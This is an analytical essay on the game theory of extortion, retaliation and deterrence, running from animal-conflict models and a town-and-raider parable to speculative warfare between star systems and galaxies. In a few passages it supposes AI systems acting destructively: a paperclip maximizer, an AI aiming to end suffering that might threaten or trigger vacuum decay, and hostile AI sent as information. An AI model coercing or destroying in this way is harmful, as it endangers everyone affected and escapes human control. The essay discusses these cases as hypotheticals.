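| Retaliator | 29.0 | −18.1 | 11.9 | 29.0 | 26.9 |
| Prober-Retaliator | 17.2 | −18.9 | 11.2 | 23.1 | 21.9 |

An *evolutionarily stable strategy* is one that no rare alternative can beat once nearly everyone uses it. Each row shows how each strategy would fare in a population almost entirely of one type. Hawks lose an average of 19.5 against each other, so a Mouse, which runs away, does much better among them.

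Bully exploits opponents that don't fight back and flees from those that do. It does badly among Retaliators, averaging 11.9 while they average 29.0, because it starts dangerous fights and then flees, sometimes with an injury. A population of Bullies isn't stable either, since a Hawk would average 74.6 in it and a Retaliator 57.1.

No strategy does better among Retaliators than Retaliator. Maynard Smith and Price therefore called it stable, while noting that Mouse does equally well.

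This is only partly good news for the town, because the animals are competing for a prize that an animal may win by hitting back. A Retaliator does well against a Bully largely because the Bully runs off and leaves the prize behind. For the animals, hitting back is therefore partly ordinary defense, but a town that burns a raider's barns gets no wheat by doing so.

The result also depends on surviving the first blow. Maynard Smith and Price note that if a dangerous move caused serious injury 90 percent of the time instead of 10 percent, Hawk would be stable, because the animal that struck first would usually win. Hawk would also do best if retreating were as harmful as a serious injury, as it might be for an animal that fights only once in its life and can breed only if it wins. A town that would lose everything by yielding is in a similar position.

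### How aggressors come back

Retaliator is hard to call stable because it ties with Mouse. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, gives a second test for such ties, which also appears in the 1973 paper. If a rare type does as well against the common type as the common type does against itself, the common type is stable only if it does better against the rare type than the rare type does against itself. Retaliator fails this test because it averages 29.0 against Mouse, the same as Mouse averages against itself.

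Mice and Retaliators never fight dangerously when they meet, so selection favors neither. The number of Mice can then drift upward, which makes aggression more successful. Maynard Smith and Price calculated that Prober-Retaliators would replace Retaliators as the main type once Mice made up more than 7 percent of the population. The payoffs in the table imply that a Bully would do better than a Retaliator above about 25 percent Mice, and a Hawk above about 48 percent. A real population would probably always contain some Mice, because young, old, sick and injured animals have to behave like them.

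Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues (1981), in *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies*, studied the same five types using equations in which a strategy spreads when it earns more than the average. They confirmed that Mice can drift in among Retaliators until aggressive types can invade. The population may then return to Retaliators and start the cycle again.

Schuster and colleagues also found that retaliation doesn't always get rid of Bullies. When the prize is worth less than the time lost in a long contest, a mixture of Bullies and Retaliators is stable, because two Retaliators waste time contesting something of little value, while a Bully that meets a Retaliator gives up quickly. With their example values, a third of the population are Bullies.

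In *Population Dynamics from Game Theory*, Zeeman considered whether small changes to the payoffs would make Retaliator properly stable. They can, but a mixture of Hawks and Bullies then also becomes stable, so the outcome depends on where the population starts. The simulated payoffs already allow such a mixture. In a population of about 58 percent Hawks and 42 percent Bullies, both types average 20.4. A Mouse that entered it would average 19.5, a Prober-Retaliator 13.6 and a Retaliator 11.4, so none of them could invade. If the ratio of Hawks to Bullies stayed the same, Retaliators would have to make up about 35 percent of the population before they did better than the Bullies.

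A region could have the same problem. A new raider soon loses his barns if nearly all the towns strike back, but if raiders are common from the start, the first few towns to strike back bear heavy losses without making raiding unprofitable.

### When others can see the anger

Retaliation is more likely to spread if others can tell in advance who will retaliate. In the late 1980s the American economist Robert Frank argued that an angry temperament can benefit its owner because people are less likely to wrong someone if they can see that person would take revenge at any cost.

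In 1992 the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari modeled a process of this kind. Evolution shapes what the players want, and the players choose rationally to get it, but how well they reproduce depends only on their material gains. A desire to punish can spread in such a model if others know who has it and act accordingly, even though punishing reduces the punisher's own material gains.

Suppose the people of one town enjoy revenge so much that they would always take it. A raider who knows this and expects them to refuse can expect to lose 22.25 by threatening them, compared with 2.25 if they would refuse but not retaliate. He therefore has about ten times as much reason to identify vengeful towns as to identify towns that would only refuse. Vengeful towns do better than towns that yield if raiders recognize and avoid them more than 29 percent of the time.

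Towns that resist without striking back need raiders to avoid them only 25 percent of the time, but a raider may still attack one to frighten its neighbors, because he loses only 5 by doing so. If the town is certain to strike back, he loses 85 and needs six payments to recover that. He could still profit if he had twenty frightened towns to collect from.

If nobody can see who is vengeful, the desire for revenge only adds to a town's losses. Animals also have a reason to pretend to be reckless, since one that others think reckless can win without a fight. Maynard Smith and Price suggest that this is why some animals' threat displays look like uncontrollable rage. But if most of the rage is fake, it becomes worthwhile to challenge animals that display it. They suggest that elephants in *musth*, a periodic state in which adult males become dangerous, may have a sign that others can't copy,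 a dark fluid that runs down the face. Other elephants avoid a male with this sign.

Being watched can also encourage aggression. *Eavesdropping and animal conflict* (Johnstone, 2001) extended a standard model of animal fights to include bystanders that learn from watching others. In the extended model, bystanders are more likely to give way to a known winner, which makes winning more valuable and dangerous fights more common. Visible anger can also help raiders, since a town will pay more to a raider who is clearly too proud to let a refusal go unpunished.

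### Weapons, revenge and demands

Selection can preserve the capacity to destroy, the readiness to retaliate or the readiness to make demands without preserving the others, so each needs to be assessed separately. For example, a town can have horsemen and torches but no wish to use them, or it can be ready to avenge a fire without wanting anyone else's grain.

Towns keep the capacity to destroy as long as it deters attackers or has some other use, as horses do on a farm. They stay ready to retaliate where raiders can recognize that readiness, or where the same raider returns often enough for retaliation to benefit the town. If neither holds, towns that don't retaliate gradually replace those that do. Raiders stay ready to make demands where enough targets yield, which means about half of them at the level of retaliation assumed above.

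In principle, a region could keep its weapons and its readiness to retaliate while extortion died out. In a population of Retaliators, for example, every member can fight dangerously but none does so first. But once Mice make up just 7 percent of the population, the better strategy is Prober-Retaliator, which is a Retaliator that also looks for victims. Similarly, a town with strong neighbors and a few weak ones might keep avenging every attack and also start testing which neighbors will pay.

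A town that already has weapons can find extortion worthwhile even when fewer of its targets yield. Suppose that keeping horsemen costs 2 a season. A town that would have to raise them to make its first threat needs more than 54 percent of its targets to yield, while a town that already keeps them for defense needs only 47 percent. If horsemen cost 10 a season, the unarmed town would need 85 percent and the armed town still only 47. The more expensive the weapons a town would keep anyway, the more they reduce the extra cost of turning to extortion.

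Intentions can also change faster than weapons. If 20 armed towns each get a new leader every ten years, and one leader in a hundred is inclined to extort, the chance that at least one such leader takes power within a century is 87 percent. He may do badly if most of his neighbors refuse and strike back. But his town already has horsemen, so his neighbors get little warning.

Even before that, neighbors may not be able to tell whether the horsemen are meant for retaliation or for making threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that preparing a counterthreat can look the same as preparing a threat. A town that arms only to avenge attacks may therefore cause its neighbors to arm too, as in Jervis's security dilemma. Once they have all armed, each also has the means to make demands.

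### When both sides think they are defending themselves

A policy of punishing only extortionists depends on knowing who they are. Suppose two towns claim the same meadow, worth 15. One bases its claim on an old inheritance and the other on a later treaty. The second town tells the first to remove its cattle or lose its barns. The second town thinks it is defending its property, but the first thinks it is facing extortion.

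If both towns always refuse extortion and avenge every attack, the first leaves its cattle where they are, the second burns the first's barns, and the first burns the second's barns in return. Each loses 85 over a meadow worth 15. Neither would have attacked a neighbor whose rights it recognized. Beardsley's remark about the Cuban missile crisis suggests that historians can disagree about which side was the aggressor even when they have access to the documents.

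*Factors of extortion scenarios* explains that distinguishing between extortion, retaliation and trade requires a "default option," the situation that would exist without the threat, as a baseline for judging who would be worse off. One possible default is what each side would have done if it only pursued its own interests. But by that standard, a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency is extortion, since a selfish person would not have helped. The law benefits most people, which may be why they see it as legitimate.

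A clear convention can prevent such fights. Maynard Smith (1974) considers contests that go to whichever animal is willing to hold out longer, where the harm to both grows as the contest continues. Suppose the first animal to arrive at a territory persists and a latecomer leaves at once. This rule is stable if both can tell who came first, even when the first arrival is no stronger. The opposite rule, under which the first arrival leaves, is equally stable in the model, provided everyone follows it.

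If both animals think they arrived first, the rule makes the fight worse, because each is prepared to hold out until it has lost more than the prize is worth. A convention that always favors the same side, such as a treaty that gives one town every meadow, can also fail because the other side has little reason to respect it.

The distinction between attacker and defender in Zagare's models also depends on a status quo that one side is satisfied with and the other wants to change. If two towns disagree about what the status quo is, each may believe it is the satisfied defender. Each then sees the other's refusal to back down as proof of aggression.

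Retaliators are especially exposed to this danger because firmness helps only when they use it in the right cases. A town that never gives way may save itself a lifetime of payments to a real extortionist. But if its opponent is another town with the same policy and a map that draws the boundary differently, it may lose its barns, when yielding would have lost it only the disputed meadow.

### False alarms

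Retaliation can also start by mistake. Lightning may set fire to a field on the night that a neighbor's horsemen are seen on the road, or a third town may light the fire to start a fight. If the burned town strikes an innocent neighbor and the neighbor strikes back, each loses 85.

Zagare notes that many theorists of nuclear deterrence regarded accidental war as the gravest danger, because they thought nuclear war was so destructive that a deliberate one was very unlikely. A small yearly chance of an accident becomes a large one over time. If the yearly chance is a, the chance of at least one accident in n years is 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. Nobody knows the real yearly chance for any pair of armed powers, so the figures below are invented.

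| Chance of an accident each year | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The danger grows quickly with the number of armed towns, because any two of them can fight by mistake. Twenty towns form 190 pairs. If each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident each year, the chance of at least one accident in the region within a century is 85 percent.

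Being ready to retaliate may still be worthwhile despite accidents. At a rate of 1 in 100, each of two towns loses an average of 0.85 a year to false alarms. If being ready to retaliate spares a town one demand of 15 every ten years, it saves 1.5 a year, more than the town loses to accidents. If it spares the town only one such demand every fifty years, it saves 0.3 a year, and the town would do better without it. But the town can't observe how many demands it would have received if it had been unarmed. If no raiders come for years, the threat of retaliation may be working, or there may be no raiders left to deter.

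A town can make accidents rarer by waiting for proof before it strikes, but only if its horsemen would survive an attack. Waiting also gives raiders a reason to hide the evidence. Suppose all the towns used to avenge every fire but now demand proof, which they can get after only half of real attacks. For extortion to be worthwhile, raiders would then need only 47 percent of towns to yield, instead of 61 percent.

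If the rate of accidents stays constant, however low it is, an accident is almost certain eventually, so lasting safety requires the rate to keep falling. If two towns start with a 1 in 100 chance per year of fighting by mistake, and halve that chance every ten years, the chance that they ever fight by mistake is only about 18 percent.

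## Applying the method to settled space

A lasting advantage for defenders looks most plausible in outer space. Assadi mentions the idea in passing, and in November 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge published an essay on how a war between galaxies might go. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, retold the essay in a 2026 video. He hopes defenders have the advantage, because then "violence won't pay and so it probably won't exist."

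All of this is speculation. Millidge, who is not a physicist, assumes two equally advanced civilizations that each use the energy of every star in their galaxy. He rules out faster-than-light travel and anything else that known physics forbids. Arithmetic can show what follows from these assumptions, but not whether they will ever hold.

### Three ways to attack a galaxy

Suppose a civilization in the Andromeda galaxy attacks one in the Milky Way, 2.5 million light-years away. Millidge thinks the attacker would have three kinds of weapon.

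*Beams* are lasers powered by *Dyson spheres*, swarms of collectors that surround stars and capture their light. A beam travels at the speed of light, so the defenders learn of it only when it hits them. But the attackers see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and their beam needs another 2.5 million years to get there. They have to guess where each target will be after 5 million years of movement.

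*Relativistic kill vehicles* are projectiles that travel at close to the speed of light and do damage by collision. They carry sensors and small engines, so they can pick targets and steer as they approach. They are slower than light, so the defenders may see them coming. At 90 percent of the speed of light, a projectile from Andromeda arrives about 280,000 years after the light from its launch. The defenders can deflect it without destroying it. If a laser burns off some of its surface, the recoil pushes it sideways and it misses.

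*Invasion ships* are the weakest weapon because they have to stop. They must carry fuel for braking, which takes extra energy to accelerate. While they brake, their exhaust points at the defenders for thousands of years, revealing their position. The ships are more fragile than plain projectiles, and any that arrive face an enemy with factories close by, while their own supplies are millions of years away. Wiblin thinks they could matter only late in a war, after other weapons had crippled the defender.

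Invasion ships are also the only one of the three weapons that could seize anything, because beams and projectiles can ruin things in another galaxy but can't hold them.

### Conquest and destruction between galaxies

Millidge makes a strong case that conquest fails. Seizing a galaxy would require millions of years of bombardment followed by an invasion, so S is enormous, and the bombardment would wreck much of the galaxy, which lowers q. Wiblin illustrates this with a *paperclip maximizer*, an imaginary AI that cares only about making paperclips. It would end up with more paperclips by using and guarding the matter in its own galaxy than by invading the next one.

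The case for defense against destruction is narrower. Millidge argues that a prepared civilization could survive by leaving its stars and living in billions of small habitats that change course at random. Attacking it would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog," in a phrase that Wiblin quotes. But survival doesn't rule out extortion, because an extortionist only needs something valuable that he can destroy with few resources, and Millidge grants that there may be plenty of it. Attackers can strike without warning at anything on a predictable path, including planets, Dyson spheres and whatever people build around the black hole at a galaxy's center.

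Dispersal also wastes some energy and rules out the dense clusters of computers that could run the fastest and most powerful minds. A neighbor might still bombard a dispersed civilization indefinitely out of spite. Millidge thinks this is unlikely because the attacker would gain so little, but he accepts that it is possible.

Firing a beam takes very little energy compared with the harm it does. Millidge supposes that a galaxy could direct 10³⁵ watts at a single target, and that tearing the Earth apart takes 10³² joules. At that power, destroying the Earth would take a thousandth of a second. Millidge says 10 microseconds and Wiblin says "a few microseconds," which are too short by a factor of a hundred or more. The correction hardly affects the argument, because a thousandth of a second of firing uses only about one part in 30 billion of the energy the attackers could direct at a target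 in a year.

The same figures show how far the defenders would have to scatter. A habitat orbiting a star would have no safe place to hide, because the attackers could spread their beam over a disk as wide as the Earth's orbit and it would still be about a billion times as bright as sunlight on Earth. If the habitat instead left its star, changed its velocity once by 100 meters per second in an unpredictable direction, and then drifted for 5 million years, it could be anywhere in a region about 3 light-years across. A beam wide enough to cover that region would be less than a tenth as bright as sunlight on Earth.

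### Objections from physics

An unsigned critique of the essay, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, raises nine objections but concludes that defense probably wins. Its most serious objection is that beams spread with distance. A beam makes a spot with a radius of about 1.22λL/D, where λ is the wavelength of the light, L the distance and D the width of the source. Millidge imagines sources thousands of kilometers wide that make spots a few hundred kilometers in radius, which is impossible over 2.5 million light-years.

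The critique says the source would have to be 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ meters wide, but its own formula gives only about 10¹¹ meters for infrared light and a 300-kilometer spot. That is roughly two thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. It is still far wider than Millidge assumed, though a civilization able to surround every star in its galaxy might be able to build one that size.

Fixed targets would be in danger even if it couldn't. Sources 1,000 kilometers wide would spread their light over a spot with a radius of about 29 million kilometers. The Earth would catch only about one part in 20 million of that light, but if the beams had a combined power of 10³⁵ watts, that would be enough to tear the planet apart in about six hours.

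The critique also points out that lasers scattered across a galaxy can't coordinate during a battle, because no signal travels faster than light. This prevents quick changes of target, but the attackers could still schedule a first strike a hundred thousand years ahead. According to the critique, defenders would also be less safe sheltering behind a black hole than Millidge suggested, because its gravity bends light around it and concentrates some of that light on the far side.

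Deflecting projectiles may be harder than Millidge implies. The critique considers a projectile of a billion kilograms, one light-hour away, and estimates that pushing it 100 kilometers off course would take 10²⁰ joules. But accelerating it to 90 percent of the speed of light takes more than 10²⁶ joules, so the attacker would still use a million times as much energy as the defender. The shortage of time is more worrying. The critique allows the defenders 4,000 seconds, the time the projectile takes to cover the distance. But its light takes an hour to reach them, so they have less than seven minutes left when they first see it.

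High-speed projectiles also pose a problem for attackers, because dust can destroy them on the way. Anders Sandberg, who studies the physical limits of what civilizations could do, told 80,000 Hours that hitting a speck of dust at such speeds is like a small nuclear explosion. Larger craft hit more dust, and beyond a certain speed no material made of ordinary molecules could withstand the impacts.

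The critique's last major objection is that Millidge's result depends partly on his assumption that opponents are equal. He does say that an advanced attacker would need few resources to destroy a young civilization. His conclusion therefore applies to old, cautious civilizations of similar strength, and many possible neighbors would not fit that description.

### What a threat from Andromeda could extract

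Wiblin remarks that an attacker with a concrete goal, such as stopping something the other civilization does, might achieve it with fewer resources through negotiation or trade, and he offers this as a reason to expect peace. But the negotiation might consist of a demand backed by a threat to burn the Dyson spheres around a few thousand stars.

Distance makes such a threat hard to use. A beam is dangerous because it comes without warning, but a threat to fire one warns the defenders. A demand from Andromeda takes 2.5 million years to reach the Milky Way. If the defenders there refuse, their answer takes another 2.5 million years to get back, and a beam fired in response takes 2.5 million more to arrive. They therefore have 5 million years between refusing and being hit.

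In that time, the defenders could disperse, and they might even move their stars. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that a huge mirror of aluminum foil could send most of a star's light in one direction, slowly pushing the star the other way. In 5 million years, such a mirror could shift the Sun by a fraction of a light-year, enough to make a narrow beam miss.

The option of dispersing also limits how much a civilization will pay to a threatener. If it can make itself safe by dispersing at a cost of 10, it won't pay 15, however much harm it would suffer if it stayed where it was.

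Delay weakens the threat further if the target cares less about the distant future. If it gives each year one millionth less weight than the year before, harm 5 million years away counts for less than 1 percent as much as the same harm today. The most that could be extracted with the threat in the base case then falls from 20 to about 0.13.

A threatener could shorten the delay by launching projectiles right behind the message, programmed to turn aside on arrival if the target has complied. They would arrive about 280,000 years after the demand. Like the automatic rockets that Khrushchev claimed to have, they would need no further decision from home. But the threatener would have to pay for the launch before hearing the answer, so K would become part of m, the cost of making the threat, and he would pay it every time. In the base case, this would reduce the average gain from 7.5 to 3 if the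 same share of targets complied. Projectiles are also the weapon that the defenders have the best chance of stopping.

What the threatener should demand isn't obvious either. Matter would have to cross the same distance as an invasion fleet and brake at the end. Energy would be easier to send, since a laser precise enough to destroy a distant planet could also deliver power to a distant collector. Information or a change in conduct would be easier still to provide. A civilization might demand that its neighbor leave a third galaxy unsettled or give up a practice it considers cruel. Sandberg imagines a civilization that cares only about reducing suffering and wants to deprive others of resources because they cause pain.

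These demands are hard to enforce. The threatener could watch its neighbor through enormous telescopes, but it would always see events from 2.5 million years earlier. A civilization that stopped complying would have 5 million years before a punishing beam could reach it. On Millidge's assumptions, extortion between galaxies probably gains the threatener little, even though destruction takes few resources.

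Messages might also do harm directly. *Space settlement and the time of perils* warns that settlements safe from physical attack could still receive dangerous AI systems or ideologies, sent as information at the speed of light. Sending them would take far less energy than a beam that could destroy a planet. But the target would have to receive the message and act on it, so it could protect itself by being careful about what it ran or believed.

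### Threats between neighboring stars

Millidge says that the defender's advantage is much smaller between neighboring stars or between factions that share a galaxy. The obstacles to extortion are smaller too.

| Distance | Time to send a message and get a reply | Longest possible warning of a projectile at 90 percent of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 light-years, between neighboring stars | 8 years | 5 months |
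| 1,000 light-years, within a galaxy | 2,000 years | 110 years |
| 2.5 million light-years, from Andromeda | 5 million years | 280,000 years |

If a target refuses a demand, the beam that punishes it could arrive after the same delay as a reply to a message. A government could therefore send a demand to a neighboring star, hear the answer and punish a refusal by destroying something, all within 12 years. It could make several demands in a lifetime and build a reputation for carrying out its threats. The target would have little time to rebuild its civilization in scattered habitats, and few people would ignore a disaster just because it was eight years away.

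Dodging is also less effective at short range. After eight years, the habitat that changed its speed by 100 meters per second would be within 25 million kilometers of where the attacker expected it. A laser powered by a single neighboring star like the Sun could light that whole region about 140 times as brightly as sunlight lights Earth, enough to threaten a habitat that would be safe from all the lasers in Andromeda.

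Sandberg expects safety to rise, fall and rise again as distance increases. In Earth orbit everything is close together, and lasers, missiles and debris are a serious danger. People who spread out farther are harder to hit, but they may become vulnerable again once others can travel easily between stars. On the largest scales, the expansion of the universe carries civilizations so far apart that they can no longer reach each other.

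Writers disagree about whether neighbors in space would have anything to fight over. *Space settlement and the time of perils* compares them to Bolivia and Bhutan, which don't go to war because they have little to do with each other. According to *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), Phil Torres considers the danger of catastrophic conflict so serious that every delay in settling space is desirable. A reply to Torres, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, says this picture is largely flawed and that the greater worry is that such arguments will keep people from flourishing in space. Extortion requires less contact than most quarrels. The threatener must know what the target has and be able to reach it, but the two don't need to share a border or trade with each other.

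### Attackers nobody can identify

Gwern Branwen's essay *Colder Wars* argues that mutual deterrence will fail in space and that first strikes are almost guaranteed, because an attack could come from any direction, devastate a planet and arrive with too little warning for anyone to respond. Branwen's preferred weapons are asteroids, comets and, at the extreme, small moons traveling at close to the speed of light.

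These weapons require vastly different amounts of energy. An attacker could nudge a comet out of the *Kuiper Belt*, a region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, with comparatively little energy, though the comet would take about half a century to fall to the inner planets. Accelerating Neptune's moon Triton to half the speed of light would be hard to hide and even harder to justify, because it would take the Sun's entire output for about 25,000 years.

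Branwen accepts that a network of telescopes with a massive laser could defeat any plausible fleet, but replies that an asteroid could carry its own laser and only has to survive until it hits. He says it isn't clear which side would win, then assumes the attacker would. The essay therefore describes a danger without showing that it is likely. Branwen also disagrees with Millidge less than he first appears to, because his essay is mostly about planets, which Millidge also considers easy targets.

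Branwen's more original point is that victims may not know whom to blame. An attacker whom nobody can identify has little to fear from retaliation. Investigators can trace a nuclear bomb from the uranium and plutonium it leaves behind, but a comet from the victim's own Kuiper Belt carries no evidence of who pushed it. One star system could steal a comet from a second and throw it at a third, which might then retaliate against the wrong party.

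An extortionist in space would still have to say where to send any matter or energy he demanded. He could demand a change of conduct instead, but a demand not to settle the next star would cast suspicion on everyone who wants that star. He could hide better by demanding something that also benefits many others, but then he would have to share the gains with them.

He would also have trouble making the target believe him. Anyone could send an anonymous demand, even without the means to throw a comet, and a target that complied could not be sure that the real attacker was satisfied. Ransomware gangs address this by using a consistent name. An attacker in space could do the same by signing all his messages with a code that only he could produce, and by announcing one small strike before it landed. This would prove what he could do without revealing where he lived, though each message and each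 strike would give his victims another chance to find him.

Secrecy is most useful to an attacker who only wants a rival gone, because he doesn't need to make a demand. He may be more dangerous than an extortionist, and concessions wouldn't stop him.

### Threats to ruin a whole galaxy

Dispersal protects a civilization from weapons that hit one place at a time. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, JordanStone (2025) discusses hazards that could start in one place and spread through an entire galaxy. Self-replicating machines might hunt down any life they found. In *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical event, a bubble of space would change to a more stable state and expand at the speed of light, destroying all the matter it reached.

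JordanStone guesses that vacuum decay has a 50 percent chance of being possible and would certainly end a galactic civilization if it happened. In a comment on the essay, Lukas Finnveden notes that the odds of technology being able to trigger it were much lower in the survey behind the 50 percent figure. He also expects advanced civilizations to detect hostile machines and destroy them in time. Sandberg adds that even vacuum decay could not destroy everything, because the expansion of the universe would keep the bubble of decay from reaching the most distant regions.

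If such hazards are real, the danger may grow with the number of settlements. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that settling more stars protects people from local disasters but creates more places where a galaxy-wide one could begin. A simple model posted in reply to JordanStone gives each planet a 10 percent chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone. A civilization on one planet has about a 10 percent chance of ending in a century. That chance falls to a minimum of about seven in a million with six planets, then rises to 63 percent with a million planets. The numbers are arbitrary, and the model assumes that nobody polices the settlements, but it shows how spreading out could reduce the risk at first and later increase it.

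JordanStone concludes that conflicts between star systems will favor offense, because the power to destroy has always exceeded the power to defend, even when war favored defenders. Finnveden leans toward defense, because targets can dodge weapons that attackers have to aim from far away. They are partly answering different questions. A bubble of vacuum decay would destroy territory without letting anyone seize it, so a galaxy exposed to it could still be defense-dominant against conquest.

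Extortion with such a weapon is difficult because carrying out the threat would also destroy the threatener. If one settlement among a million equal ones used it, the total harm to the others would be nearly a million times the harm to itself, a better ratio than any raider's. But like the minority in Christiano's example, the settlement would lose everything it had, and most agents in that position would back down if the others refused their demands.

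The most believable threatener is one that doesn't care about surviving. JordanStone suggests an AI built to end suffering on an enormous scale. Such an AI might regard the end of the galaxy as an improvement, in which case K would be below zero and nobody could hope it was bluffing. It would still have a reason to bargain if it thought the others could end the suffering more reliably than vacuum decay would. If it preferred destruction to anything they could offer, it would have no reason to warn them.

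An agent that wants to survive could threaten to run a risk instead. For example, a settlement might carry out experiments with a small yearly chance of causing vacuum decay and offer to stop in exchange for a concession. This is what Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance", and the settlement could sustain it for years if the yearly chance was small enough.

In either case, the threatener would have difficulty proving that the threat is real. A raider can burn one strip of wheat, but nobody can demonstrate vacuum decay on a small scale. The threatener might have to explain how the device works, and then every settlement that understood the explanation could build one.

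The others might give in even if they seriously doubted that the threat would be carried out. If a settlement demanded 1 percent of everything they owned, their critical risk would be only 1 percent. But a hundred such demands would take everything. In a galaxy with a million settlements, the others would eventually have to refuse one, and the settlements they had already paid would still have their devices.

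## Choosing measures against coercion

Over ten threats in the base case, the towns hand over 90 in grain and lose 80 in a fire. A measure that reduces one loss can leave the other unchanged or increase it. For example, if every town handed over grain at once, nothing would burn, but the raiders would collect 150. Choosing a measure therefore starts with deciding which loss matters more.

### Payments and executed threats

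Moorhouse and MacAskill separate the same two losses in *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), an essay on whether people with different values could bargain their way to a very good future. In their example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat many animals unless he gives her resources, which she would spend on things he considers worthless. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed.

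People who won't make threats themselves lose the most from payments to those who do. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that people with the right moral view may be among them, and that they could lose most of what they own even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

How much executed threats matter depends on how a moral view adds up good and bad. In the essay's scenario, these threats take up a small but meaningful share of all resources, and the question is whether the future could still be "mostly great," meaning that it achieves most of the value it could have had.

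| How the view counts | Bad things don't weigh much more than good ones | Bad things weigh much more |
|---|---|---|
| Good has an upper limit, and good and bad go into one total | Likely | Unlikely |
| Good has an upper limit, and good and bad have separate totals | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Good has no upper limit | Uncertain | Unlikely |

To see why separate totals matter, suppose a civilization has 1,000 worlds and executed threats ruin ten of them. Each ruined world is as bad as a flourishing one is good, and this view caps the good at one flourishing world's worth. Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the cap leaves 980 worlds' worth of good, far above the cap. With separate totals, the good stops at 1 while the bad reaches 10, so the bad outweighs the good. If the bad is also capped at 1, the two cancel and the future is worth nothing.

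If a view sets no upper limit on value, every world counts, so much depends on whether its holders can trade for most of the worlds or find uses for them that also satisfy others. It is doubtful that they can do either, even without threats.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that preventing such threats deserves a lot of effort, even if it requires sacrifices. They assume that a meaningful share of resources is used to carry out threats, but don't estimate how likely that is. They say they haven't studied the subject deeply, and that people who have are reluctant to publish because learning about threats can make someone more likely to use them.

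### What each measure changes

The town has six main kinds of measure to choose from, and most of them need somebody else's help.

| Measure | What it changes | Who must cooperate | Sign of failure | Effect on deterrence by punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backups, dispersal, hardening | Lowers H | Usually nobody | Protected towns still pay | Makes the protected town harder to punish |
| Retaliation, joint punishment | Raises K | Enough towns to share the losses | Fires go unavenged, or members make false accusations | Strengthens it |
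| Visible refusal | Lowers y | Most likely targets | Towns pay in secret | None |
| Inspection, disarmament | Removes the means | Everyone who could attack | Towns turn inspectors away | Removes it too |
| Law, enforceable agreements | Replaces threats with bargaining | All the strongest parties | Strong parties ignore rulings | Replaces private revenge with a court's penalties |
| Surrogate goals | Makes an executed threat harmless | The threatener | Raiders still threaten the wheat | None, if the town avenges the harmless act as well |

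### Reducing the harm

A town can lower H by storing grain with a neighbor, spreading it over several barns, or roofing the barns with slate. Halving H from 80 to 40 cuts the largest demand the town would accept from 20 to 10. But a raider who then asks for 9 still gains an average of 3.9 per threat if six towns in ten pay. H would have to fall to about 10 to make his threats unprofitable.

He could also respond by burning more often. If he carried out two refused threats in five instead of one in four, the ceiling would rise to 16. He could then ask for 15 again and gain 7.2 per threat, almost as much as before. He loses so little by burning that protecting the wheat hardly reduces his income unless something else keeps p down. Protection would still reduce the damage from ten threats from 80 to 64.

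If slate and storage lower the demand on a town from 15 to 9, a town that pays once a season saves 6 a season. It shouldn't spend more than that on them if lower payments are the only benefit. It should also test its reserves before it needs them, since some ransomware victims had backups and paid anyway.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that extortionists look for the most vulnerable target. One town's slate roofs may therefore send the raider to a neighboring town. The essay also suggests holding wealth in forms that a threatener can't use, such as knowledge instead of money. A town that spends its surplus on a school has less grain for a raider to demand, though he can still threaten to burn the school.

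Hardening also affects punishment, because raiders can protect their own property against retaliation. Suppose that towns strike back after half of all fires, so that a raider breaks even if 47 percent of targets yield to his threats. If he alone halves the harm that an attack does to his property, his break-even share falls to 34 percent. If everyone does the same, the demand also falls to 9, and the break-even share returns to about 48 percent. General hardening therefore leaves extortion about as profitable as before, but with smaller payments and smaller fires. A town should worry more when a known raider hardens his buildings than when its neighbors harden theirs.

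### Punishing together

Twenty towns can impose large losses on a raider without burning anything if they all stop buying from his village. If each town's trade was worth 4 to him, he loses 80. If a boycott follows every fire, threats are profitable only when more than 61 percent of targets yield, the same figure as when every burned town strikes back. The towns lose the trade too, but a boycott of the wrong village is much easier to undo than a fire. A boycott works only against raiders who have something to sell. *Factors of extortion scenarios* makes the related point that a generally good trading partner already has some protection, since threatening it means losing its business.

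The boycott also makes a policy of refusal easier to sustain, because threats become unprofitable once 39 percent of targets refuse, rather than 86 percent.

The same essay considers whether a target would do better to split up. Suppose the town becomes ten hamlets. If they all avenge each other, a raider who threatens one hamlet can gain only a tenth as much as before but can lose just as much. If he threatens all ten at once, each has a reason to hold out and hope the others pay. But if the hamlets don't help each other, he can rob them one at a time. *Factors of extortion scenarios* leaves open whether splitting up or joining together works better.

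A serious weakness of joint punishment is that members can use it for extortion themselves. *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments* (Barron and Guo, 2019) models a manager who deals with a series of workers, each for a short time. Each worker decides how hard to work, and then the manager decides whether to pay him. No single worker can punish her for cheating, so she pays only because he could tell later workers, who would stop working for her. But a worker who has done nothing can also threaten to tell them she cheated him, and she pays him to keep quiet. Since each worker gets the same money whether or not he works, none of them does.

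A league of towns could fail in the same way. If the league burns the barns of half the people its members accuse, a false accusation does an expected 40 units of harm. A town with no horsemen could therefore demand up to 40 units, twice what the raider can get in the base case, by threatening to accuse a neighbor falsely. In the early days of eBay, sellers similarly threatened to leave bad reviews of buyers who complained.

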